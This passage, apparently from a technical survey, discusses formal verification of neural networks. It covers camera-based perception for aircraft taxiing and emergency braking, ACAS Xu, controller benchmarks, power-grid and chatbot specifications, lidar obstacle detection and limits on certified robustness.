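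Including the camera makes the network much larger. For images of only 16 by 16 pixels, the camera needs 17,408 units for each runway edge, compared with two layers of 128 units in the controller. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible positions into 4,096 regions. The verifier took 76 seconds per region on average, so checking them all at that rate would take more than three and a half days. Their model also leaves out noise and shades of grey. Mitra and colleagues describe another team that built simple three-dimensional roads out of triangles. The largest, with 800 triangle edges, took about an hour to analyse.

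Pedestrians are harder to draw than runway edges, but driving simulators already draw them. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed making the simulator part of the statement to be proved. In a simulator, programmers have decided what appears on the screen when a scene contains a pedestrian at a given place, so "shows a pedestrian" has an exact meaning there. If s lists the parameters of a scene, g is the simulator and p is the perception network, the requirement is

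for all s, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

The network has to recover the scene from an image of it with a small error. Engineers can leave out irrelevant parameters of the scene and require it to recover only the number and positions of the pedestrians. A separate program then decides how to drive, and engineers can verify that program against each country's traffic rules without repeating the proof about perception.

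This is a proper specification for detecting pedestrians, at least simulated ones, but nobody has come close to proving it for a realistic simulator. The verifier would need the simulator written as a formula, and a realistic scene can have thousands or millions of parameters. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried a toy problem with black-and-white images, in which each obstacle is one white pixel and the bottom half of the image is the danger zone. They left the results for a later version of the paper. A full proof would also depend on simulated pedestrians looking enough like real ones, much as the proposals for guaranteed safe AI depend on their world models.

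### Learned image models

Engineers can also train a network to produce the images. Akinwande and colleagues recount how Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft in 2022, using a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on images from the X-Plane flight simulator. In a GAN, one network learns to generate convincing images while another is trained to distinguish them from the training images.

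The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for differences between images taken from the same position and heading. Katz and colleagues first trained a smaller generator to imitate the original, with 232,000 parameters instead of 2.76 million. Then they connected it to the network that estimates the aircraft's position. The combined network has four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of an 8 × 16 grey image, because the pixels are now internal to it. They divided the starting positions and headings into 16,384 cells (128 × 128) and analysed the system with standard verification tools.

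Such a guarantee covers only the images that the generator can make, so Katz and colleagues also measured how well the generator reproduces the range of plausible images. The two extra numbers each vary between −0.8 and 0.8 but have no physical meaning, so a safety engineer can't tell from these limits whether the generator can make an image of a wet runway at dusk.

Akinwande and colleagues replaced those numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, and call the result a stochastic world model. For taxiing, a version with 231,000 parameters scored 0.904 for structural similarity to held-out simulator images, where 1 means identical. The generator from Katz and colleagues scored 0.849 with about the same number of parameters. The improvement makes a later proof more informative, but Akinwande and colleagues' own verification results are for an emergency brake, not for taxiing.

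In that task, a simulated car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images, and another chooses how hard to brake. The verifier divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as unsafe if the verifier finds even one failure that starts in it. Cai and colleagues introduced the task in 2025 and left 38% of the cells unresolved in the version with grey images.

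| Image model | Who verified it | Cells proved safe | Cells found unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the unresolved cells in the last row, 1,822 had not yet been analysed, so the limit of the method is unclear. The second row is an advance in computation, since the verifier settled every cell. But the GAN in that row had a similarity score of only 0.449. It reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses much of its structure. The most complete proof therefore applies to images that look rather unlike the simulator's, which are themselves only imitations of a real street.

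The more accurate networks were also harder to verify. Given about 10 GPU-hours for each network, the verifier proved 120 cells for a small distance-estimating network with an average error of 0.384 metres, but only 10 for a larger one with an average error of 0.166 metres. The larger network uses attention, for which verifiers still lack good bounds. Stating the requirement for the whole system doesn't remove the computational obstacle if the proof still has to analyse the network.

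### What remains unproved

Mitra and colleagues favour perception contracts but say that nobody can formally verify one with the tools for verifying networks. A perception contract relates the network's output to the aircraft's true position, which is not in the pixels or the weights. In the D, S ⊨ R scheme, the contract becomes part of D. Engineers can prove that the aircraft stays on its strip if the position estimate is never wrong by more than 4 metres, but they have to establish by observation that the error stays within that limit.

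An image model turns the contract into a formula that a verifier can check, but D must then include a new assumption, that the real camera only produces images the model allows. The specification now links pixels to the world, but only under this assumption. For learned models, Akinwande and colleagues admit that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two reasons an estimate can be wrong. Something may have disturbed the image, or the network may be inaccurate even on an undisturbed image. They bound the first kind of error with a verifier and use that bound to prove that the vehicle stays safe, assuming that the second kind is zero. They could include the second kind if somebody supplied a bound, but they consider such a bound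 very hard to derive in general. Suppose a verifier proves that pixel noise moves the taxiing aircraft's estimate by at most 0.3 metres. The contract then leaves 3.7 metres for the network's own inaccuracy, and no one has proved that the inaccuracy stays within that limit.

The objection is logically correct, but moving the assumption still helps a great deal. Nobody could check the claim "the camera produces an image in P" because nobody could define P. "The estimate is within 4 metres" has units, and a single test drive with accurate positioning equipment can refute it. Engineers can also learn from the safety proof how much accuracy they need, whereas a limit of 1/255 per colour value has no obvious connection to staying on a runway. However, many successful drives don't prove that the contract will hold on later drives.

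The aircraft also can't check the contract in flight, because it doesn't know its true position. Suppose the network always reports a position 5 metres too far to the left. With k = 0.5 and no wind, the steering program steers the aircraft until it settles 5 metres to the right of the line, where the network reports a distance of zero. Nothing on board indicates a problem, and the next gust to the right pushes the aircraft off its strip. The sequences of estimates that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived can serve as a runtime monitor because they don't refer to the true position. Such a monitor may catch an estimate that jumps about, but it can miss a steady error like this one, because the estimates can look the same as those produced by good steering. An independent source of position would reveal the error.

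### Verification combined with validation

If the contract has to rest on measurement, engineers can include the measurement in the guarantee. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps. Mitra co-wrote the paper, so the proposal comes partly from the people who stated the objection.

The first step resembles the confusion matrix. Engineers divide the vehicle's possible states into small tiles and record what the network reports in each. They then calculate a range for each probability instead of a single value. If the network reported the wrong side in 2 of 1,000 images, the range would include error rates up to about 0.72%. In the second step, a model checker finds the worst combination of probabilities within these ranges and calculates the resulting probability, 1 − β, that the vehicle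 stays safe.

The third step takes place where the vehicle will be used, say at a new airport. Engineers collect new pairs of true and estimated positions there and use Bayes' rule to work out which error rates are now plausible. The share of this probability that falls inside the old ranges measures how well the old model fits the new airport. If it is 1 − γ, the combined guarantee has the form

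Pr[ Pr(the vehicle stays safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

The inner probability concerns what may happen on a drive, and the outer one concerns whether the model is right about this airport. When conditions change, the guarantee weakens by a stated amount instead of becoming invalid without warning. This answers the objection as well as anything could, because it replaces the claim of proof with a measure of how strongly the data support the contract.

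The experiments use much simpler settings than an airport. In the first, a simulated vehicle heads for a point, and its estimate of the point's location contains random errors generated without any images. Peper and colleagues compared four sets of data from the original conditions with ten from conditions that added a constant error to the estimates. The model fitted the original conditions with a confidence of 65% to 78% and the changed ones with a confidence of 0%, so the method separated the two groups. However, the changes were large enough to reduce the vehicle's success rate from 100% to at most 50.5%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes, for which an engineer would most need the method, because they couldn't establish which group those belonged to.

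The vehicle never failed under the original conditions, but the model checker could only guarantee success with a probability of about 58%. The guarantee also depended heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate test, reducing their width from 0.8 to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed probability for the same vehicle from 6.7% to 69.5%.

The second experiment does use images. A small car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy pictures. The model checker guaranteed a 99.91% probability of success, but from a start where the car was already moving at top speed and needed only about four more steps to reach the goal.

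Another weakness is that Peper and colleagues report the median confidence across tiles, while their theorem applies to the minimum, which is the most cautious choice. They report the median because the minimum is often very low, as some tiles have few data. For the taxiing aircraft, the median could still be high even if the network had become unreliable near one edge of the runway, since most tiles would be elsewhere.

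Validation also needs the true state, which is easy to obtain on a runway because positioning equipment can record the aircraft's distance from a line that is always there. For the pedestrian brake, an engineer can write the contract in one sentence: whenever a pedestrian stands in the lane within 24 metres, the system reports a pedestrian at a distance of at most 25 metres. Under this contract, the stopping-distance proof for the distance sensor also applies to the camera. A second condition would have to limit false reports.

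But the aircraft's steering program can tolerate an error of several metres, whereas a brake has nothing to respond to if the network misses a pedestrian. To measure how often this happens, the manufacturer needs people or other sensors to find the missed pedestrians.

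## Whether the difficulty survives a change of input or of program

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that reads camera images and has to recognise people. If engineers can't prove that it complies, that failure doesn't show which of these features is responsible. Changing one feature at a time is a better test. If neural networks cause the difficulty, it should persist when a network reads speeds and distances instead of images, and disappear when engineers write the detector by hand. If perception causes it, it should disappear in the first case and persist in the second.

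| Program and input | Example | Is there a formal statement? | Is the proof too hard to compute? | Could the premises be false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on images | Pedestrian detector | Not for the full requirement | Often | Yes, and they are hard to check |
| Network on measured quantities | Aircraft collision avoidance | Usually | Rarely for one decision by a small network, often for a long series of decisions | Yes |
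| Hand-written program on images or lidar | Lidar obstacle detector | For "something is there", not for "a pedestrian is there" | Less often | Yes |
| Hand-written program on measured quantities | Brake with a distance sensor | Usually | Rarely for short programs | Yes |

The evidence for these four cases is uneven because engineers write code by hand when they can say exactly what it should do, and often train networks when they can't. A simple comparison of networks with hand-written code therefore also compares tasks that are hard to specify with tasks that are easy to specify. Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft is a useful exception because engineers have solved it both with and without a network.

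### ACAS Xu

Large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of an impending collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing a newer family of systems, ACAS X, which includes ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. The developers of ACAS Xu modeled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and stored the computed solution in a large table that maps sensor measurements to advice. The table took up so much memory that researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate it. According to *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the FAA was exploring an implementation that used these networks.

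Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft, its relative heading ψ, and the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int. It calculates a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 units and 13,305 parameters.

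*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, lists ten properties that the networks should have. The third says that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards this one. With distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, it reads

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, |θ| ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

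⇒ s_clear > min(s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right)

where s stands for a score. Nobody has to define what an aircraft looks like, because every symbol on the first line is a number that the network receives. The missing set P from the pedestrian example is here just a box with five sides to specify.

Some of the original attempts to prove these properties never finished, but in the 2026 competition three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that the property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47. Even SuperSimple, which does no branching, settled 92 combinations.

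Some of the refutations reflect the choice of property more than a fault in the network. The third property is false for three of the 45 networks, and *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports finding the violations in the first region of inputs examined. Those three networks handle cases where the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another minute or more, so "clear of conflict" may be good advice. *Reluplex* didn't test the property on those networks.

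Satisfying the property also does little to show that aircraft will avoid a collision. Two aircraft flying towards each other at these speeds approach at about 1,940 feet per second, so they cover 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds. Turning at 3 degrees per second for that long would move an aircraft sideways by only about 7 metres. The property is worth checking because breaking it is a gross error. But a network could satisfy it and still give useless advice half a minute earlier, when a turn would have helped.

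A proof of all ten properties would still assume that the sensors measure the other aircraft's position correctly and that the aircraft turns as advised. It would not show that a series of advice keeps the aircraft apart, because each property concerns a single decision. A proof about the original table would have the same limitations. An engineer could check the third property on the table by going through the entries in the relevant range, whereas checking it on a network takes a verifier. Replacing the table with networks therefore made the proof harder to compute but did not change the specification or the assumptions about the world. This supports people who blame neural networks, but only for the difficulty of computation, which verifiers have largely overcome for networks of this size.

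Hand-written code can be hard to verify too. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) describes the 15th annual competition for tools that verify ordinary programs, and the competition would have little purpose if those programs were easy to verify. The distance-sensor brake is easy to verify because it makes a single comparison and has no loops.

Another advantage of measured inputs is that experts can interpret what a verifier finds. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* looked for patterns of active and inactive units in one ACAS Xu network, much as Geng and colleagues did for handwritten digits. The patterns could be converted into ranges of distance, angle and speed, and collision-avoidance specialists confirmed new properties found this way. They would have learned much less from a range for each of several hundred pixels.

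### Controllers that act many times

A controller's decision changes the situation in which it makes the next one, so a proof about one decision is often not enough. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools that verify a network together with the motion of the machine it controls. The 2026 comparison included four tools and 12 benchmarks. None of the controllers takes images as input, and they have at most 12 inputs and about a thousand units.

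One benchmark is close to the emergency brake. A car follows another at about 30 metres per second, and a network with five layers of 20 units controls its acceleration. The network receives the distance to the car in front, the relative speed and three other numbers. When the car in front brakes, the distance D has to satisfy

D ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v

for the next five seconds, where v is the speed of the following car. At 30 metres per second this means keeping at least 52 metres away. All four tools proved it, in between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

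So a neural network can pass the kind of test that the camera-based brake can't, for a requirement that drivers would recognise. But the proof assumes the network receives the exact distance between the cars. A real car would need a sensor to measure it, and the benchmark leaves out both sensor errors and the task of identifying the car in front. It also covers a narrow range of situations, with the following car's initial speed, for instance, varying by only 0.2 metres per second.

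VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend instead of turning. It consists of nine networks with 100 hidden units each, and the system selects one according to its previous advice. In the benchmark, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards its altitude. Let h(k) be the other aircraft's relative altitude after k seconds. The requirement is

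|h(k)| > 100 for k = 1, 2, …, 10

whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the limits that the advice allows. Most advice leaves three choices per second, so there can be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices in ten seconds. Three tools attempted the benchmark, and they simplified it by fixing the pilot's behaviour in advance. The pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

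| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot chooses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

The refutations show that the networks don't always keep 100 feet of vertical distance, but they don't show a near collision, which Sasaki and colleagues define as less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same time. In the benchmark, the aircraft remain horizontally separated for 25 seconds, while the requirement covers only the first ten. The formal requirement is therefore stricter than it needs to be to rule out a near collision. The report also lists advice to "descend at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound and presumably should be feet per minute. A verifier given the wrong unit would prove or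 refute the wrong statement.

Assumptions about things outside the network can also reverse a result. In another benchmark, a network has to swing a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does so if the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse a network that reacts continuously, and it found that the pendulum then arrives too late. Both results can be correct because they concern different timing. A real computer can't react continuously, so the proof with fixed steps is more relevant, but it would be of little use if the installed computer updated the command at a different rate.

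Computation remains difficult for some of these small controllers. Two tools could not determine whether a spacecraft approaching another stays below a speed limit that depends on its distance, even though its network reads only two positions and two velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear speed limit, since the network and the motion are comparatively simple. JuliaReach, one of the two tools, finished the proof only after the range of initial velocities was halved. The choice of method also matters a great deal. For a small four-rotor drone, JuliaReach needed a range of starting values 100 times narrower in each of six quantities, while CROWN-Reach proved the full range in about 58 minutes and CORA in 33 seconds.

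The tools in this comparison reach almost the same verdicts on the same 12 benchmarks as they did in 2025, although JuliaReach has become faster on several. Small uncertainties can grow each time the controller acts, so a tool that handles one decision easily may produce a range too wide to be useful after 50. This problem occurs even without images, which suggests that perception does not fully explain the difficulty.

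### Power grids and databases

Physical laws can provide a specification for a network with many more inputs than ACAS Xu. Electricity grid operators must decide how much each power station should produce to meet demand. Solving the equations for this exactly takes time, so researchers train networks to predict the solution. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of such networks, with 22 to 402 inputs and 4,000 to 680,000 parameters.

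The specification covers four kinds of limit: how much each generator can produce, how much power each line can carry, what voltages are acceptable, and whether power balances at each junction. For a junction i, the last of these has the form

|pᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ| ≤ δ

where pᵢ is the power that generators and customers together add at the junction, pᵢⱼ is the power that flows from it to junction j, and δ is the permitted error. Power can't disappear at a junction, so engineers know what the right-hand side should be for a perfect prediction. The same physics applies to every grid, and nobody has to collect labelled examples to define a balanced junction.

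In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems, proving 62 and refuting 6, even though the equations contain sines and cosines, which make the bounds harder to compute than for plain ReLU networks. This is a strong result for a network that performs a useful task, but the designers chose the changes in demand and the permitted errors partly by testing whether a simple attack could find a counterexample. A grid operator would want to base δ on what the equipment can tolerate. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in demand don't exactly match physical laws, so some of the cases the proofs cover may never occur on a real grid.

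Verification is even easier for a learned index, a network that takes a search key, such as a customer number, and predicts where a database stores the record. The specification lists ranges of keys and the positions that the network may predict for each range. Engineers can read the correct positions from the database itself, so they need neither a camera nor a model of the world, although they have to update the specification when somebody adds records.

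This benchmark also includes networks that estimate how many records match a query or choose the quality of a video stream. The largest has 37 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties. The designers simplified some of the original systems to suit the verifiers, replacing a learned index made of several networks with a single larger one. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that neural networks are hard to verify whatever they process. A large network can be verified if the property is narrow enough and the correct answer is known exactly.

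Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. The networks take 400 to 800 sensor readings recorded over time, about as many as the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. One kind of property requires the prediction to move in the expected direction when the readings shift by 5% to 20% in a given direction. Seven verifiers each settled all 62 problems. However, the robustness properties change only 2 to 16 of the readings, which makes them much easier than properties that change every input. The best verifier settled only 80% of the CIFAR-100 image problems, but the two sets of problems differ too much for these rates to show how much harder images are in themselves.

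### Sentences and boxes

It can be hard to formally define what a system should do even when perception isn't a problem. A chatbot, for example, receives exactly the characters a person typed, without glare, blur or an obstructed view, but engineers still struggle to write down what it should do.

European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when somebody asks. Written in the form a verifier needs, the requirement would be something like

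for all texts x that ask whether the speaker is a machine, f(x) says that it is

People can ask whether they are talking to a person in countless ways, including slang, misspellings and jokes. A rule for recognising the question should include "Am I talking to a real person?" but exclude "Do you like films about robots?" A rule that did this correctly in every case would solve the hard part of the task, just as a formal definition of a pedestrian would for a vision system. People who trace the difficulty to perception are right that a definition is missing, but the same difficulty arises wherever a requirement depends on a category that people recognise by judgement.

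The safeNLP benchmark addresses this problem with two small networks of about 4,000 parameters each. One decides whether a sentence asks if the speaker is a robot, and the other deals with medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. The language model Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the small network receives 30 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings.

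The designers took sentences that belong to the category and rewrote each one in many ways that should preserve its meaning. They changed letters and words, and had another language model rephrase whole sentences. Then they computed the embeddings of all the versions and drew the smallest box around them. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the smallest and largest values of the i-th number, the specification is

for all z with aᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, 30, class(z) = positive

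This is completely formal. In 2026 the two best verifiers settled all 1,080 problems within the limit of 20 seconds each, proving 418 and refuting 662. Computation was no obstacle, so any remaining doubt is about what the proofs mean.

A box can contain much more than the sentences used to draw it. If embeddings had only two numbers and two versions of a question landed at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box around them would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), although neither version is near those corners. If an unrelated sentence landed there, the specification would require the network to put it in the same category. With 30 numbers, a box has 2³⁰ corners, or about a billion, and a few dozen rewrites can't come close to most of them. Nearly all of a 30-dimensional cube's volume lies outside the largest ball that fits inside it, which fills only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube.

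The box may also leave out sentences that belong in it, because a rephrased question can have an embedding just outside it. Many points inside the box may not be the embedding of any sentence. A counterexample at such a point refutes the formal property without identifying a text that the network would misclassify, so the 662 refutations are not necessarily 662 misclassified questions. To find out whether the network misclassifies any questions, someone would have to search for real sentences near those points.

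The proofs also don't cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpreting of the sentence. If it gave "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a doctor?" nearly the same embedding, the small network could not tell them apart, even if it satisfied its specification. Cheng and colleagues' proof about the last layers of the Audi network has the same limitation.

Attempts to prove properties of whole language models have mostly avoided properties that depend on what the text means. For example, the 2026 work on GPT-2 described earlier concerns small changes to the model's internal numbers. Another option is to check the form of the output. "The answer contains no web address" can be written as a rule about characters, and a short program can check each answer before the user sees it, without any proof about the model.

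Engineers can sometimes calculate bounds on how often a model would break such a rule when answering one fixed question. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word piece, so a program can follow the most likely continuations and add up their probabilities. Suppose the complete answers it has examined have a total probability of 91%, with 90% from answers that obey the rule and 1% from answers that break it. The answers that make up the remaining 9% could obey or break the rule, so the probability of breaking it is between 1% and 10%. This calculation requires no sampling and, because the rule is about characters, no definition of meaning. But it covers only one question at a time, and a rule such as "the answer contains no harmful medical advice" does depend on meaning.

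### Finding obstacles with lidar and without learning

The remaining case is perception without a neural network. A lidar sends out laser pulses in known directions and times their return to measure the distance to whatever they hit. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Ayoosh Bansal and colleagues analysed an existing hand-written program that finds obstacles in lidar data. They derived strict limits on what it can detect, which engineers can use to work out how good the sensor must be.

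Geometry supplies the first part of such an argument. If neighbouring beams are separated by an angle α, in radians, they are about αd apart at a distance d. An object of width w facing the sensor is therefore hit by at least

⌊w / (αd)⌋

beams in each horizontal row that reaches it, where the brackets mean rounding down. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, the spacing at 24 metres is 8.4 centimetres, so at least four beams in a row hit a person 40 centimetres wide. At 80 metres the guarantee falls to one beam. The person's coat makes no difference to this count, provided that it reflects enough light for the sensor to register.

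The program then has to decide which returns belong together. Take two neighbouring beams that measure distances d₁ and d₂, with d₁ the larger, and draw a line between the two points they hit. The program calculates the angle β between this line and the longer beam:

tan β = d₂ sin α / (d₁ − d₂ cos α)

If both beams hit a person 20 metres away, β is nearly 90 degrees. If one passes the person and hits a wall at 25 metres, β is 0.8 degrees. With a threshold of 10 degrees, the program groups the first pair and separates the second. A wall 30 centimetres behind the person would give about 13 degrees, so the program would merge the person with the wall. This may not matter for an emergency brake, because the program has still found an obstacle at 20 metres.

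Each step is a formula that an engineer can check, and the formal statement concerns an object's size and distance rather than its appearance. The premises are that laser light returns from the object, that nothing blocks the beams, and that the step that removes the road surface does not also remove a low obstacle. Engineers can test these premises, but heavy rain or a very dark surface could make them false.

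The requirement is also much narrower than "detect every pedestrian". Like the distance-sensor brake, the program can't distinguish a person from a traffic cone, so a car that relied on it alone would break SMIRK's rule against needless braking.

Bansal and colleagues' later design, Perception Simplex, tries to keep the strengths of both kinds of program. Neural networks still identify objects, while the hand-written detector checks whether they have missed an obstacle. If it finds one that the car might hit, a separate controller takes corrective action, such as braking. In simulation, the design prevented collisions with obstacles the networks had missed, within the limits derived for the detector. The guarantee holds even when the networks miss an obstacle, but it doesn't cover what they report about an obstacle's identity or future movement.

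This success depended at least as much on the lidar as on the hand-written code. The lidar measures distances directly, so engineers can use the geometry of its beams to define "an object at least this wide within 24 metres" in terms of its readings. They could require a neural network to satisfy the same definition, although the proof would probably be harder to compute. Nobody has shown that a hand-written program can be proved to find pedestrians in camera images, and its programmer would still need the definition that the network's developers lacked.

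### Proving that an answer is the best fit

Cameras can support a different sort of guarantee when the task is geometric. Luca Carlone and colleagues study programs that work out an object's position and orientation from points matched between a sensor's data and a known model of the object. Some matches are wrong, often because another program has paired points that only look alike. The program has to find the position and orientation that fit the correct matches without being told which matches are correct.

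An ordinary search can settle on a poor answer because every small change makes the fit worse, even though a much better answer exists elsewhere. Carlone's group therefore also solves an easier version of the problem that gives a lower limit on the error of any possible answer. If the program finds an answer with an error of 12 and the lower limit is also 12, that answer is the best one. If the limit is only 7, a better answer may exist. TEASER, a method that Yang, Shi and Carlone published in 2020, uses this idea and can work even when more than 99% of the matches in the data are wrong.

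This is a proof about perception, completed separately for each input while the program runs. It requires no training, but it can take heavy computation, because finding the best fit among many wrong matches is a hard search problem. Perception programs that don't use neural networks can therefore also face a computational obstacle.

The best fit can still be far from the truth. For example, seven measurements of a 10-metre distance might include three close to 10 and four readings of 14 caused by a reflection. A program that chooses the value supported by the most measurements will pick 14, and a certificate can correctly prove that no other value fits better. Carlone has derived conditions, which he calls estimation contracts, under which the best fit must be close to the true value. In this example, it would be enough for the correct measurements to agree closely and outnumber the wrong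 ones. The program can't confirm that from the seven numbers alone, because they don't show which ones came from the reflection.

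## How far ambiguity in the perceived world limits what can be proved

A proof that a detector answers correctly on every image presupposes that every image has a correct answer, but the correct answer is sometimes in doubt. This could limit what anyone can prove, however good the network and the verifier are. By contrast, when reflections mislead a program about how far away an object is, the object is still at a definite distance. How serious the limit is for images, and whether engineers can remove it, depends on where the doubt comes from.

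### Sources of doubt

Some categories have vague boundaries. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, but never as a pedestrian. Whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian depends on how the category is defined, so a sharper camera wouldn't provide the answer. A definition that includes everybody on foot would cover her, but it would still be unclear whether it covers somebody coasting with one foot on a pedal.

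In other cases the category is clear but the image lacks the information needed to assign it. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) includes a photograph that looks like a cat but could also show the back of a dog. The animal is one or the other, but the camera did not record which. Fog and glare hide pedestrians in the same way. A better sensor often helps in these cases, since a thermal camera can pick out a person in the dark, but a better definition of the category does not. Usually neither helps if the person is behind a parked van.

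People who label images also disagree and make mistakes. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected a distribution of human labels for every test image in CIFAR-10 to create CIFAR-10H. According to Zhang and Sun, over a third of the images received more than one label. Most of this disagreement is slight. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of the images an uncertainty score below 0.1. It also reports that as classifiers improve, the images they still get wrong tend to be the ones people disagree about. The photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so higher resolution would probably resolve much of the disagreement, and rechecking the labels would catch simple mistakes. A verifier can't do this checking. Geng and colleagues show a handwritten digit officially labeled 7 that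 follows the activation pattern they had verified for 1, and the proof doesn't establish whether the label or the pattern is wrong.

Missing information also affects data that doesn't come from cameras. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 data sets and found nearly identical inputs with different labels in five of them, most of which had been converted to yes-or-no values. If a hospital records only whether a patient is over 60, a program can't distinguish a 61-year-old from a 95-year-old.

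Finally, the rule itself can be vague. Even a driver who knows the exact position of every car may not know whether they are obeying "keep a safe distance" until someone decides how many metres are safe.

### A limit on robustness where nothing is ambiguous

Local robustness is limited even when the label of every input is certain. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the true class changes from A to B at 0. To be robust at x, the network must be correct at x and give the same answer for every input within 0.1 of x.

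Wherever the network switches from A to B, the inputs within 0.1 of the switch fail the robustness condition. They cover a length of 0.2 out of 2, or 10% of all inputs. If the network switches at 0, these are exactly the inputs within 0.1 of the true boundary. Moving the switch to −0.1 rescues the inputs just above 0, but the network is then wrong between −0.1 and 0 and not robust between −0.2 and −0.1, so it still loses 10%. A network that never switches is wrong half the time. No verifier can therefore certify more than 90% of the inputs, however good the network is. For a radius of ε, up to one half, the ceiling is

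1 − ε

The example becomes ambiguous if a coin toss decides the true label of each input within 0.1 of the boundary. Any network will then get half of these inputs wrong, so the best possible accuracy is 95%. Statisticians call the unavoidable 5% the Bayes error. The ceiling on certified accuracy stays the same, because a network that switches at 0 already fails certification on the same inputs. The ceiling falls to 80% under a stricter definition, which requires the network to match the true label of every input in the region instead of just the label at the centre. The region then can't touch the ambiguous zone, which rules out every input within 0.2 of the boundary.

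Zhang and Sun generalise this argument. Requiring robustness has much the same effect as blurring the data, since each label spreads over the region around its input and the classes overlap more. They prove that this blurring can never reduce the Bayes error. They then measured the effect on points arranged in two crescents, for which they had an exact formula. Requiring robustness within a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, and they calculated a ceiling of 85.72% on certified accuracy. A network trained for certification reached 84.24%, within 1.48 percentage points of that ceiling.

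### The estimated ceiling for photographs

Zhang and Sun estimate that robustness can be proved for at most 67.49% of CIFAR-10 images when each colour value can change by up to 2/255. If the figure is right, no amount of computation will produce a proof for the remaining third.

There is reason to doubt this result because it relies on an estimate of the distribution of photographs. Nobody has a formula for that distribution, so the estimate places a smooth bump around each known image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and with so many dimensions the estimated overlap between cat and dog images depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

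Their formula can also give a ceiling that is too low. Suppose the interval from before has a gap, with all class A inputs below −0.12 and all class B inputs above 0.12. A network that switches at 0 is then correct and robust at radius 0.1 on every input, so the true ceiling is 100%. The formula blurs the data twice and gives about 99%. The error is small here, but it means the formula doesn't give a strict upper limit.

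*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured distances between images directly and reached a much more optimistic result. In four standard image sets, the distance between the closest images of different classes was typically three to seven times the radius used in robustness tests, apart from a handful of noisy examples. A network that is correct and robust on nearly all these images can therefore exist. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because this one concerns only the images in a sample, while the other is meant to describe all the images that the sample might have contained. The gap between classes also depends on how the images were chosen. The paper notes that some dogs may look like cats, but that standard image sets are "quite clean" and mostly leave such pictures out.

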